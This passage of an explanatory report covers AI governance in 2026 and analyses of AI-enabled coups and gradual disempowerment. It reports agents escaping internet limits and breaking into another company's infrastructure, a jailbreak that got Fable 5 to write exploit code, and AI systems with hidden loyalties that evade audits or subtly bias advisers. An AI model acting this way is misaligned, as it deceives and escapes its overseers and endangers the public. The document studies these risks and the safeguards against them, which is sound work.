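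The Commission has also been slow. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing replies. OpenAI released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 between the first requests and that point. Opening proceedings could worsen relations with Donald Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

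Since 2 December, the EU has banned outright the sale and use of one narrow class of AI systems, those that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach 7% of a company's turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. Banning "nudification" apps is much easier than withdrawing a leading model that thousands of European firms rely on. The EU has postponed its rules for AI in sensitive uses, which the Act calls high-risk, to December 2027 and August 2028.

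### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

The United States has no licensing system for AI, but it issued the fastest refusal of 2026. On 12 June, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received an export order from the Commerce Department that took effect immediately.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the order after learning of their report. The order required a suspension only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut the model down for Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

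The government never published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export law as the most likely basis. The law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. Finding flaws in software does not fit easily under a power meant for weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left unsettled whether the law applies.

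The evidence for the order was also thin, at least on Anthropic's account. The company found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The best counterargument, from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*, is that Anthropic had judged the same underlying model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so a method that easily defeated them would be serious.

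Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the suspension according to *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026), and customers regained access the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (The Next Web) links the decision to Anthropic's security commitments, which included giving government testers earlier access to new models and a share of its computing power. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

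In this case the government could suspend access to the model within hours, but it relied on another company to tell it what the model could do. Anthropic objected more broadly to how the decision was made. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### Bodies that can test, investigate or punish

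The UK's AI Security Institute, the US government and private groups helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. They spent thousands of hours and found no method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. The institute can publish or pass on what it finds, but it can't forbid a release, and it relies on developers for early access.

CAISI, its American counterpart, belongs to the Commerce Department and can't forbid anything either. It has also lost influence within the government. In an executive order of 2 June, the president asked developers to submit new models 30 days before general release, but divided the testing among several bodies, including the National Security Agency, instead of giving CAISI the central role. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The public and smaller foreign governments may now learn less about new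 models even as the US government learns more.

American states have written binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to get permission before a release. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales. Illinois passed an outright ban in 2025, but only on companies offering psychotherapy by AI.

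The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to produce documents and can act against unfair or deceptive conduct. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can't license models, and its cases often take years. Its most useful power may be over false promises, since a company that misdescribes its safety practices may be deceiving customers.

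Courts can overrule the executive branch, but only after somebody sues. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the main rulings came about six months after the blacklisting. An ordinary lawsuit over Fable 5 would have taken many times longer than the suspension lasted. Courts may matter more through liability, because a developer that might have to pay for harm can become more careful before any regulator has written a rule.

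### Congress after November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. From January 2027 they will control committees and hearings, and can use subpoenas to force executives to testify and companies to produce records. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, though they have not required it, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Senator Ed Markey promised so many subpoenas that technology executives would "need to plant new forests", according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

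Congress gains much less power to impose bans. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding Trump's veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026) counted 237 House seats for the Democrats, with some races still undecided. Democrats still have leverage through budgets, confirmations and must-pass bills. Their proposals include independent audits before release and a right to sue developers when AI causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person.

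Democrats disagree among themselves on licensing, liability and taxes. A Democratic Congress is more likely to affect state regulation, because it probably won't override state laws. A draft bill from earlier in the year, by a Republican and a Democrat, would have replaced state rules on AI development in exchange for mandatory audits of frontier developers.

The table compares these bodies as they stood in December 2026.

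| Body | What it can see | What it can refuse | Speed | Strongest action so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, incident reports, models it evaluates | Access to the EU market | Months | Requests for information |
| US Commerce Department | What developers and its testers share | Access by foreign nationals | Hours | Export order on two models |
| California and New York | Safety frameworks, incident reports | No release in advance | Days for reports, longer for fines | Reporting duties, New York's from 2027 |
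| FTC | Documents it demands | Unfair or deceptive conduct, usually afterwards | Months or years | Inquiry |
| UK and US testing institutes | Models that developers submit | Nothing | Weeks | Tests before release |
| Congress | Testimony and records, from January 2027 under Democratic control | Whatever a new law forbids | Years, without a crisis | Requests and hearings |

No public body combines good information, a clear power to refuse and the ability to act quickly. The Commission has the best legal powers but has barely used them.

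### Companies that police themselves

Self-regulation is a serious alternative to public regulation because a developer knows more about its models than any regulator does and can cancel a release within hours. But nobody can make a company keep regulating itself.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the company said it would pause other tool-based training and testing of its most capable models. Anthropic also suspended some riskier training for several weeks over the summer. These pauses delayed the companies' work, but each company decided what to stop and when to resume, and outsiders had to rely largely on what it chose to publish.

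Competition limits how much an AI company will restrain itself. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but indicated that it wouldn't pause alone because the least cautious developers could then catch up. A company's safety rules may also serve its own interests. Anthropic stopped Fable 5 from helping with work on rival language models, citing the danger of faster AI progress, but critics suspected that it wanted to hold back competitors. Anthropic had planned to hide these refusals from users, but dropped the plan after a backlash.

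On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House accord with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia in an attempt to give self-regulation a common form. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, set up an internal team to check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

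On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the White House, CNA reported. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for controlling their models. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" for a board committee to have met to review compliance. The deadline for hiring the auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor is meant to use.

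The company pays the auditor, and the findings go to the company's own board. A board committee can demand changes, but it answers to shareholders, who may want the next model released. The government's Super Intelligence Force can ask about progress but has no published rule to enforce. Outside pressure would have to come from the FTC or investors, if a company claimed controls it didn't have.

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a stronger version in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. Private bodies would verify developers' practices, and the government would charter and audit those bodies, much as bank supervisors watch how a bank manages risk without approving every loan. The private bodies would then have to answer to the government as well as to their clients, but the government would need supervisors who can tell a good audit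 from a bad one.

### Money and expertise

AI companies and their backers also try to influence who writes the rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes two opposing groups that spent money on the 2026 elections. Public First, which Anthropic and its chief executive Dario Amodei help fund, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules. Leading the Future, which the investor Marc Andreessen and others fund, spent at least $54 million to support lighter rules. The groups fought hardest over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who was running for Congress. He lost the primary after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

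Spending didn't determine the overall result. Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 won, but many of those winners held safe seats. The two groups' disagreement also complicates the usual account of an industry capturing its regulator. Strict rules can suit a company that already has large safety and legal teams, while a smaller competitor struggles to comply.

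Groups outside the AI industry can also capture a regulator. Ball expects therapists, screenwriters and teachers' unions to use a central AI regulator to protect their jobs, which would keep it busy with matters that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

Officials may find dependence on developers' knowledge harder to avoid than lobbying. After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for such bypass methods. The scale rates each method by how much ability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. These criteria are sensible, and the government had no agreed standard. But if officials adopt the scale, the companies will have defined when the government should step in. Anthropic also offered staff and tools to evaluators, who would then run better tests but find it harder to work without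 the company.

### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply this idea to AI that can match skilled people at most mental work. They think a society could leave the corridor in two ways. A state that uses AI for surveillance and control could become despotic. If private groups gain the same abilities while government stays slow, the state could lose its authority and become what they call an "absent Leviathan".

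They expect both dangers to arise in ordinary administration. Officials now use discretion when they grant a permit or open an investigation. If software makes those decisions, leaders can apply a policy to millions of people at once, with fewer officials able to object. If agencies keep their old procedures instead, AI-written applications, tax schemes and lawsuits may overwhelm them.

Samuel Hammond had described that second outcome in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a speculative scenario published by the Foundation for American Innovation. In it, AI-assisted cases overwhelm the courts in the 2030s, and companies move their disputes to private arbitration. Tax audits become rarer, and consumers trust private rating systems more than public inspectors. By the 2040s, private owners of infrastructure decide who may deploy new AI systems. Hammond models this on ride-sharing in New York, where taxis'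 share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and much of the practical regulation passed from a public commission to the apps.

A government that falls behind new companies can still catch up if the companies need to operate in its territory and the public wants it to act. In 2018, for example, New York City capped the number of ride-sharing vehicles and set minimum pay for drivers. An AI developer that can serve a country from abroad needs that country's permission less, although it still needs paying customers there.

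The events of 2026 give some support to both fears. The Commerce Department withdrew a product worldwide with a letter it never published, and the European Commission learned about break-ins from the newspapers. A state can be heavy-handed with one company while knowing little about what the others are doing, so the corridor may depend less on how much power a state has than on how well informed and accountable it is.

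### Acting early or late

Regulators who act early know little about the technology, but if they wait, companies may become too important to restrain. Ball argues for waiting because he thinks early rules shape everything built on top of them, so a mistake could last. For example, a government worried about AI systems that escape control might restrict open-weight models and later discover that those models were the best protection against a few companies growing too powerful.

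Ball also criticises laws that define their scope by the computing used to train a model. California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance to a third each year, then after three years a developer could match such a model with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the threshold. Ball would base the threshold on a company's research spending instead.

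In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Charlie Bullock (not the Bullock of the corridor paper) argue that governments should build up their ability to regulate before they know whether they will need it. They propose reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, testing capacity and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and developers would face few restrictions in the short term. They want governments to start early because an agency needs years to hire experts and set up secure offices, and can't do it in the middle of a crisis.

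Ball, like Winter and Bullock, supports transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, and he backed California's SB 53 after opposing a stricter bill the year before. They still disagree about whether to give officials broad powers in advance. Winter and Bullock want the authority ready for an emergency, while Ball worries about what interest groups will do with it in the meantime.

Fable 5 weakens the case for waiting to regulate, because the government intervened even without a prepared process. Just Security warned that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option except private, one-off orders. If a country postpones AI regulation, a department that can stretch an old law to fit may impose it anyway.

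## How a few people inside an institution could take power

Katja Grace doubted that a small group of Americans could have used the nuclear monopoly of the 1940s to rule the world, even if the United States as a whole could have. The group would have needed bomber crews, engineers and tax officials to cooperate. Sufficiently advanced AI could do those jobs. The few people who controlled the AI might then control the institution that owned it, along with any lead the institution had built up in technology, wealth or legal authority.

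Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes in detail how a few insiders might use AI to take power. It concerns AI that beats top human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. No army has such robots yet, so the argument is based mainly on how coups have worked without AI.

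### Why coups have needed so many people

In a military coup, officers use force or the threat of force to replace the government. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on their office one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but military coups are rare in mature democracies.

A small part of an army may be able to carry out a coup. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so each backs the side he expects to win. Plotters therefore try to appear to have already won. They capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or they call the commanders together, declare that everyone has agreed, and wait to see if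 anyone objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could succeed this way if the other soldiers didn't know that most of their colleagues opposed the coup.

The same expectations protect a democracy, because an American officer who receives an unlawful order expects colleagues to refuse it, which makes refusing safer. Plotters who win over the army still need civilians. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back, because soldiers alone couldn't make the country function.

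Executive coups also depend on cooperation. A president who wants to spy on opponents needs officials to do the spying and a justification they can accept. Some will work slowly, and others will talk to journalists. But these obstacles can fail. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Davidson thinks established democracies are more vulnerable to this slow kind of coup than to a military one.

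### AI staff who obey their leaders

The Forethought report identifies three conditions that would weaken these protections: AI staff loyal to an institution's leaders, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

AI staff become dangerous when they can replace the people whose refusal could stop a leader and the institution tells them to put that leader's orders first. The report describes a hypothetical army that buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first if the two conflict, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order.

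The leader could do all this in public. Davidson thinks a robot army that simply obeyed the president would violate the purpose of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. The army wouldn't have to replace all its soldiers. He suggests it would be enough for 10% of the military's AI systems to be loyal to the plotter if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The president could then clear protesters from the streets, jail officials who disobeyed and give their jobs to AI. Strikes would achieve little if AI could also do the strikers' work.

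Armies could prevent this by dividing command. If each junior officer controlled only a few autonomous weapons, a general would need many of them to agree before using a large force. Alternatively, large operations could require approval from several senior officials, and a court could have a veto. The report also suggests an off-switch that works independently of the AI's judgement. Most of these measures would slow an army down, so commanders who fear losing a war may resist them.

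### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it advances a particular person's interests without its users, operators or auditors knowing. Like a spy, it can do its official job well while working for someone else.

For a secret loyalty to lead to a coup, someone must have enough control over a developer's work to build it into an AI system, and colleagues and auditors must miss it. A government or army must then come to rely on the system. Forethought worries most about company executives. At present an executive would need help from employees, who could expose the plan. If AI systems did all the research, the executive could give them instructions that no other person saw, and they might build the same loyalty into their successors. Someone outside the chain of command could eventually control military software.

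Some early evidence suggests that AI models can have hidden loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train such loyalties into open-weight models in ways that evade audits based only on the models' behaviour. The paper also mentions a frontier model, already in public use, that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Outsiders noticed this behaviour, and giving biased answers is much less serious than helping someone carry out a coup.

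Davidson sees several practical obstacles to taking power through a model with a hidden loyalty. A company would have to worry that someone might test a stored copy of the model with better methods five years later. General-purpose models probably wouldn't control weapons directly, so a compromised model would have to influence the design of hundreds of specialised systems, which contractors and the military would also check.

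The plotters would also have to trust their own AI. A model that can deceive auditors might be deceiving its makers too. Davidson replies that executives could have much better tests than outsiders do, and that they might have decided to deploy the model widely anyway. But Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* describes how, during a test in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, and attacked targets unrelated to their assignment. Executives who have seen this might be less willing to rely on AI agents to follow orders in a coup.

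Auditors have a better chance of finding hidden loyalties if they can examine a model's internal workings, its training data and the code used to train it. Developers can make such loyalties harder to introduce by giving different teams control of different stages of training and requiring several people to review each change. These rules must also apply to the most senior executives, whom Forethought considers the greatest threat.

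### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

If everyone had equally good AI, opponents could use theirs to resist a coup. The report predicts that access will narrow in two ways. Higher costs, faster AI research or a government merger could reduce the number of leading developers. Inside each developer, fewer people might be able to use the best models. Executives could restrict their employees' access for security reasons but exempt themselves, and researchers whose jobs AI had taken over would no longer need access.

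The report estimates that by 2030 a leading company might be able to run millions or billions of AI workers, if each needed no more computing power than a human brain. A president with exclusive use of such a workforce could search the law for loopholes and tailor a message to every voter. Someone with a large lead in hacking could take over many military robots at once, especially if the robots shared software flaws. In the most extreme scenario, a company secretly designs and builds its own weapons in automated factories, with no human workers to raise the alarm.

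Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough on its own. He thinks a plotter would most likely use it to work out how to get loyal AI into the army. In 2025 he thought strategic planning would develop later than coding or mathematics, because it is hard to train AI on political decisions whose results take years to appear. But he had been surprised by studies that found AI nearly as persuasive as the most persuasive people.

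Developers and governments could reduce this danger by giving the same tools to people who can check one another, such as auditors, employees and legislators from different parties. Some tools are too dangerous to publish, so the report recommends sharing them with several trusted groups and having more than one group monitor their use.

The three conditions also reinforce one another. For example, AI systems that do research and obey a chief executive could build hidden loyalties into other AI systems, and an AI adviser with a hidden loyalty could give the executive's opponents bad advice.

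### Which insiders are best placed

The three likeliest groups start with different advantages.

| Group | What it already controls | What it still lacks | Most plausible route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of frontier developers | The newest models, computing power, decisions about training | Armed force, legal authority, a way past their own government | Hidden loyalties, or making officials dependent on their AI |
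| Heads of government | Command of the armed forces, appointments, emergency powers | Their own frontier models, officials and soldiers who will obey illegal orders | Openly putting loyal AI into the army and civil service |
| Military officials | Troops, weapons, classified networks | Political legitimacy, their own frontier models, the support of other commanders | Taking over AI systems that the army relies on |

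Heads of government may have the easiest route to power because they can present each step as a lawful use of their office. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published under the pseudonym nonplus (2026), estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because their government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

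These figures come from intuition and a simple model whose inputs are also guesses. Davidson's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States is just as rough. He explained it by imagining two necessary steps, each with a 40% chance, which gives 16%, and then wondered whether to add together the risks from companies and presidents. The estimates are best read as a sign that both writers take the danger seriously.

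The two largest routes on nonplus's list are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. In the second, the company supplies the models and the leader supplies force and legal authority. They might not need an explicit agreement. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, warns that a developer might build the executive branch's preferences into its models without being asked if it expects faster approval in return.

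Military officials may have an easier way to create the expectations that Singh describes, though they lack a president's legitimacy and a company's models. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the army asks the same AI system for strategic advice. A few officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The false report would come from a source that soldiers trust and consult every day.

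A coup could also make a country more powerful abroad. Davidson thinks that even if the United States led in AI, it would probably not dominate other countries as long as power within it stayed divided, because its companies would undercut one another abroad and many Americans value allies and trade. A dictator could stop that competition and exploit the country's lead fully enough to gain decisive power abroad.

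### The path through Project Fortress

In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar describes a fictional scenario in which a company's leaders gain control without a coup. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Competitors, including some in China, follow within months. The US government responds by merging all American AI development into Project Fortress, under a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers.

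By 2032, AI companies provide most of the government's tax revenue and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president wants to block a merger between Apex and its competitor Paradox AI. The merged company would control 60% of the computing used for American AI. Economic models produced for the council predict that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, and the president's proposal fails. The council's AI systems all run on Apex's technology and subtly favour the company, but less advanced models can't detect the bias.

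By 2035, Apex and Paradox executives control the systems that draft most proposals, evaluate the options and decide what information reaches the rest of the council. They could take over openly but don't need to. The American economy has tripled. If that took six years, it grew by about 20% a year, roughly the pace of Christiano's four-year doubling.

Apex never has a majority on the council. It gains influence by supplying the advice that the other members use to judge it. The merger with Paradox matters so much because a second, independent set of advisers might have exposed the bias in 2032. The story is weaker on foreign rivals, because Hadshar doesn't explain how every other economy has stagnated by 2035 when Chinese developers were only months behind in 2029. She presents the story as a simplified illustration, not a forecast.

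### Why a gradual takeoff cuts both ways

A gradual takeoff gives other people time to respond. Rivals can copy a leader's models, auditors can improve their tests, and legislators can decide who may command autonomous weapons before an army buys many of them. While a company still needs human staff, employees who notice something wrong can warn outsiders.

But managers can use the same years to replace those employees, and each replacement can be reasonable. In another of Forethought's examples, a developer builds AI to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones, but managers argue that this would make it less productive. Later a ministry might automate its paperwork to shorten waiting times, and an army might automate its drones because an enemy has done so. None of these decisions is part of a plot, but together they reduce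 the number of people who could refuse an unlawful order. A coup might eventually become easy, even for a leader who had never planned one.

The extra time a gradual transition provides helps overseers only if they track how many people would still have to cooperate for an unlawful order to take effect. A country could also lose that benefit within a few months if a war led its government to deploy robot soldiers before anyone had settled whom they should obey.

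### Objections

Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so powerful AI may spread too quickly for any small group to keep it to itself for long. Wider access would do less to stop a small group from using loyal AI staff to take power. As Davidson points out, people with equally good AI still couldn't install it in the army's robots, because the government owns and controls the robots.

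Physical and institutional limits are a stronger reason for doubt, at least in the near term. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) examines eight obstacles to military AI, using autonomous drones as its example. The obstacles include cultural inertia, industrial problems, testing requirements and difficulty making new systems work with old ones. An army that struggles to adopt drones will not soon replace its infantry with robots. Forethought would answer that a few battalions have been enough for past coups and that a crisis could lead governments to skip tests. An executive coup needs even less hardware, because replacing officials with AI doesn't require robots.

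Courts, legislatures, rival companies and the press would also resist. Hadshar accepts that people who have power now will fight hard to keep it, but only if they can tell what is happening. Secrecy, rapid change and biased AI advisers could make it harder for them to tell. Some people who doubt that AI itself will take over also worry about concentrated power. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger because AI will filter the information people receive, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

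Warnings about coups could also make one more likely. If a president and a chief executive each believe the other is preparing to seize control, each has a reason to act first. Hadshar takes this risk seriously, and adds that closer government oversight of AI companies might prevent a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so. She recommends less hostile language and measures that are hard to misuse, such as audits. In many settings, Davidson likewise prefers to talk about "system integrity" and checks and balances.

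Milder language may help people cooperate, but it won't reassure someone whose rival could seize power. To be reassured, each side needs to see that the other is under real constraints. Keeping quiet about this risk would also achieve little now, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that a single company, person or country could use AI to impose its interests on others.

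### Safeguards in 2026

Versions of the main safeguards exist, but most are voluntary or incomplete.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | AI helping someone seize power | Developers write their own rules, and some military contracts contain limits |
| Audits | Hidden loyalties | Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors |
| Several suppliers | One compromised model controlling everything | The Pentagon has several suppliers but has excluded Anthropic |
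| Shared access | A few people having far better AI than everyone else | Developers can choose to let government agencies test models before release |

Usage rules are the most developed of these. In its constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, Anthropic instructs Claude not to help any group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic itself asks. The constitution covers the company's general-access models, so versions built for special purposes may follow different rules.

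Forethought also wants AI to obey the law, but the law can be least clear during a coup, when two authorities both claim to be legitimate. Whoever automates an army also decides, perhaps without noticing, which side it will take in a future constitutional crisis. If the AI always deferred to a court, the judges could use it to take power themselves. Davidson suggests that AI could predict what the judges would decide if they were acting in good faith. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that some illegal acts have turned out well, such as the American colonies' break with Britain, and Davidson agreed that this was a real problem.

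The audits under the White House accord are a modest start. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority has the power to receive the reports or impose sanctions. An auditor could also cover the accord's main concerns without looking for a loyalty to the chief executive, who may influence the board that receives the report.

Using several suppliers is more a result of competition than a safeguard against coups. Davidson proposes a stricter arrangement in which one company's AI operates a military robot and another company's AI can shut it down. A plotter would then have to compromise both AIs. Buying from several companies doesn't provide this protection if each supplies a different part of the army.

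Access to AI models before release goes mainly to the executive branch, but Forethought wanted legislators from all the major parties to have it too. If only agencies that answer to the president see the strongest models early, this helps restrain companies but may strengthen the president.

Anyone powerful enough to attempt a coup might remove the safeguards against it first. Forethought's report responds that some safeguards are hard for one party to remove alone, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms without the supplier's consent. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic exposed a weakness in that response, since a government can punish the supplier and buy from a competitor. The report argues more convincingly that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent some attempts.

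One of Davidson's newer ideas is to store a copy of every important model securely outside the company. Auditors would compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the copy matched the model in use, and could test it again years later with better methods. An executive who had hidden a loyalty in the model couldn't destroy the copy and wouldn't know how good the later tests would be.

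## How power can shift with no winner and no clear warning

In the routes to power described so far, a state, a company or a few insiders end up in charge. People could also lose their influence without any other person or institution gaining it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen as AI slowly replaces the workers, officials and soldiers that institutions have always needed. According to the paper, companies and governments would only have to keep choosing the cheaper or faster option, even without a sudden jump in capabilities or AI systems that conspire against people.

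### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also have influence without trying, because an economy needs workers and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than elections do. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for more than a century about 60% of the country's output has gone to pay for labour. People earn most of their money by working and spend it on things they want, so firms make those things. If AI did the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

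Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do. AI could take over that judgement as well, which might leave displaced workers without more complex jobs to move to. Firms can copy an AI worker in minutes, and they don't owe it a minimum wage or social security contributions. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer train for it, so employers have fewer human candidates even before the AI is good enough to do the work.

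People might stay rich and still lose their say over the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. This could feel like a boom. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. In a simple model based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first as the share of tasks that only people can do falls steadily to zero, but they collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that workers will keep their influence.

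The argument about culture is similar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, and a community that adopted ruinous ones tended to lose out to its neighbours, which limited how harmful a custom could become. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read, an idea could spread even if it ruined everyone who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art now reaches more people than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

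Their example of an idea that spreads through machines is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. This is weak support for a theory of culture, because Sydney still depended on people, who spread it because they found it entertaining.

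Governments have also needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, which is partly why they built schools and extended political rights. Oil revenue can weaken this need because it lets rulers pay off elites and the army without taxing ordinary citizens, who then have less say. Tax revenue from AI companies might have the same effect. But Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. Whether a country has such institutions before AI revenue arrives may matter as much as where its money comes from.

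### Why the checks may fail together

Economies, cultures and states normally restrain one another. A government can tax companies that replace their workers, and an angry public can vote out a government that refuses. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these checks will be enough, because the influence each system has on the others can also spread harm. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes.

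Fixing a problem in one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The payments solve the immediate problem of lost wages, but they also make citizens depend on a state that no longer relies on them for money. If the government also regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains control over what they hear. Giving voters more direct power would help limit that control, but would leave the state more exposed to whatever shapes voters' opinions.

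Competition discourages restraint, because a country that keeps people in jobs AI could do better may fall behind one that doesn't. The richest countries could end up being those whose citizens have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight and faster democratic procedures, but they admit nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

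### Getting what you measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a related decline. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A developer can train an AI to win votes for a candidate by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Training an AI to help voters decide whether to support her is much harder, because nobody can score the answer soon afterwards. AI would therefore improve an institution's ability to hit its targets much faster than its ability to serve the purpose behind them.

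A police force judged by reported crime could use AI to discourage complaints. Companies could raise profits by manipulating customers and winning over regulators. Investors' wealth would grow on paper, but AI advisers would mislead them about what their money was achieving.

People would notice some of these failures and correct them with better measures or specific bans. Eventually the system would become too complex for people to repair without AI, and the AI that did the repairs would have its own measurable targets. Many voters might feel that something had gone wrong. Educated observers would disagree about whether it had, because people really would be getting richer for a while and the manipulation would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

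### Companies that trade with one another

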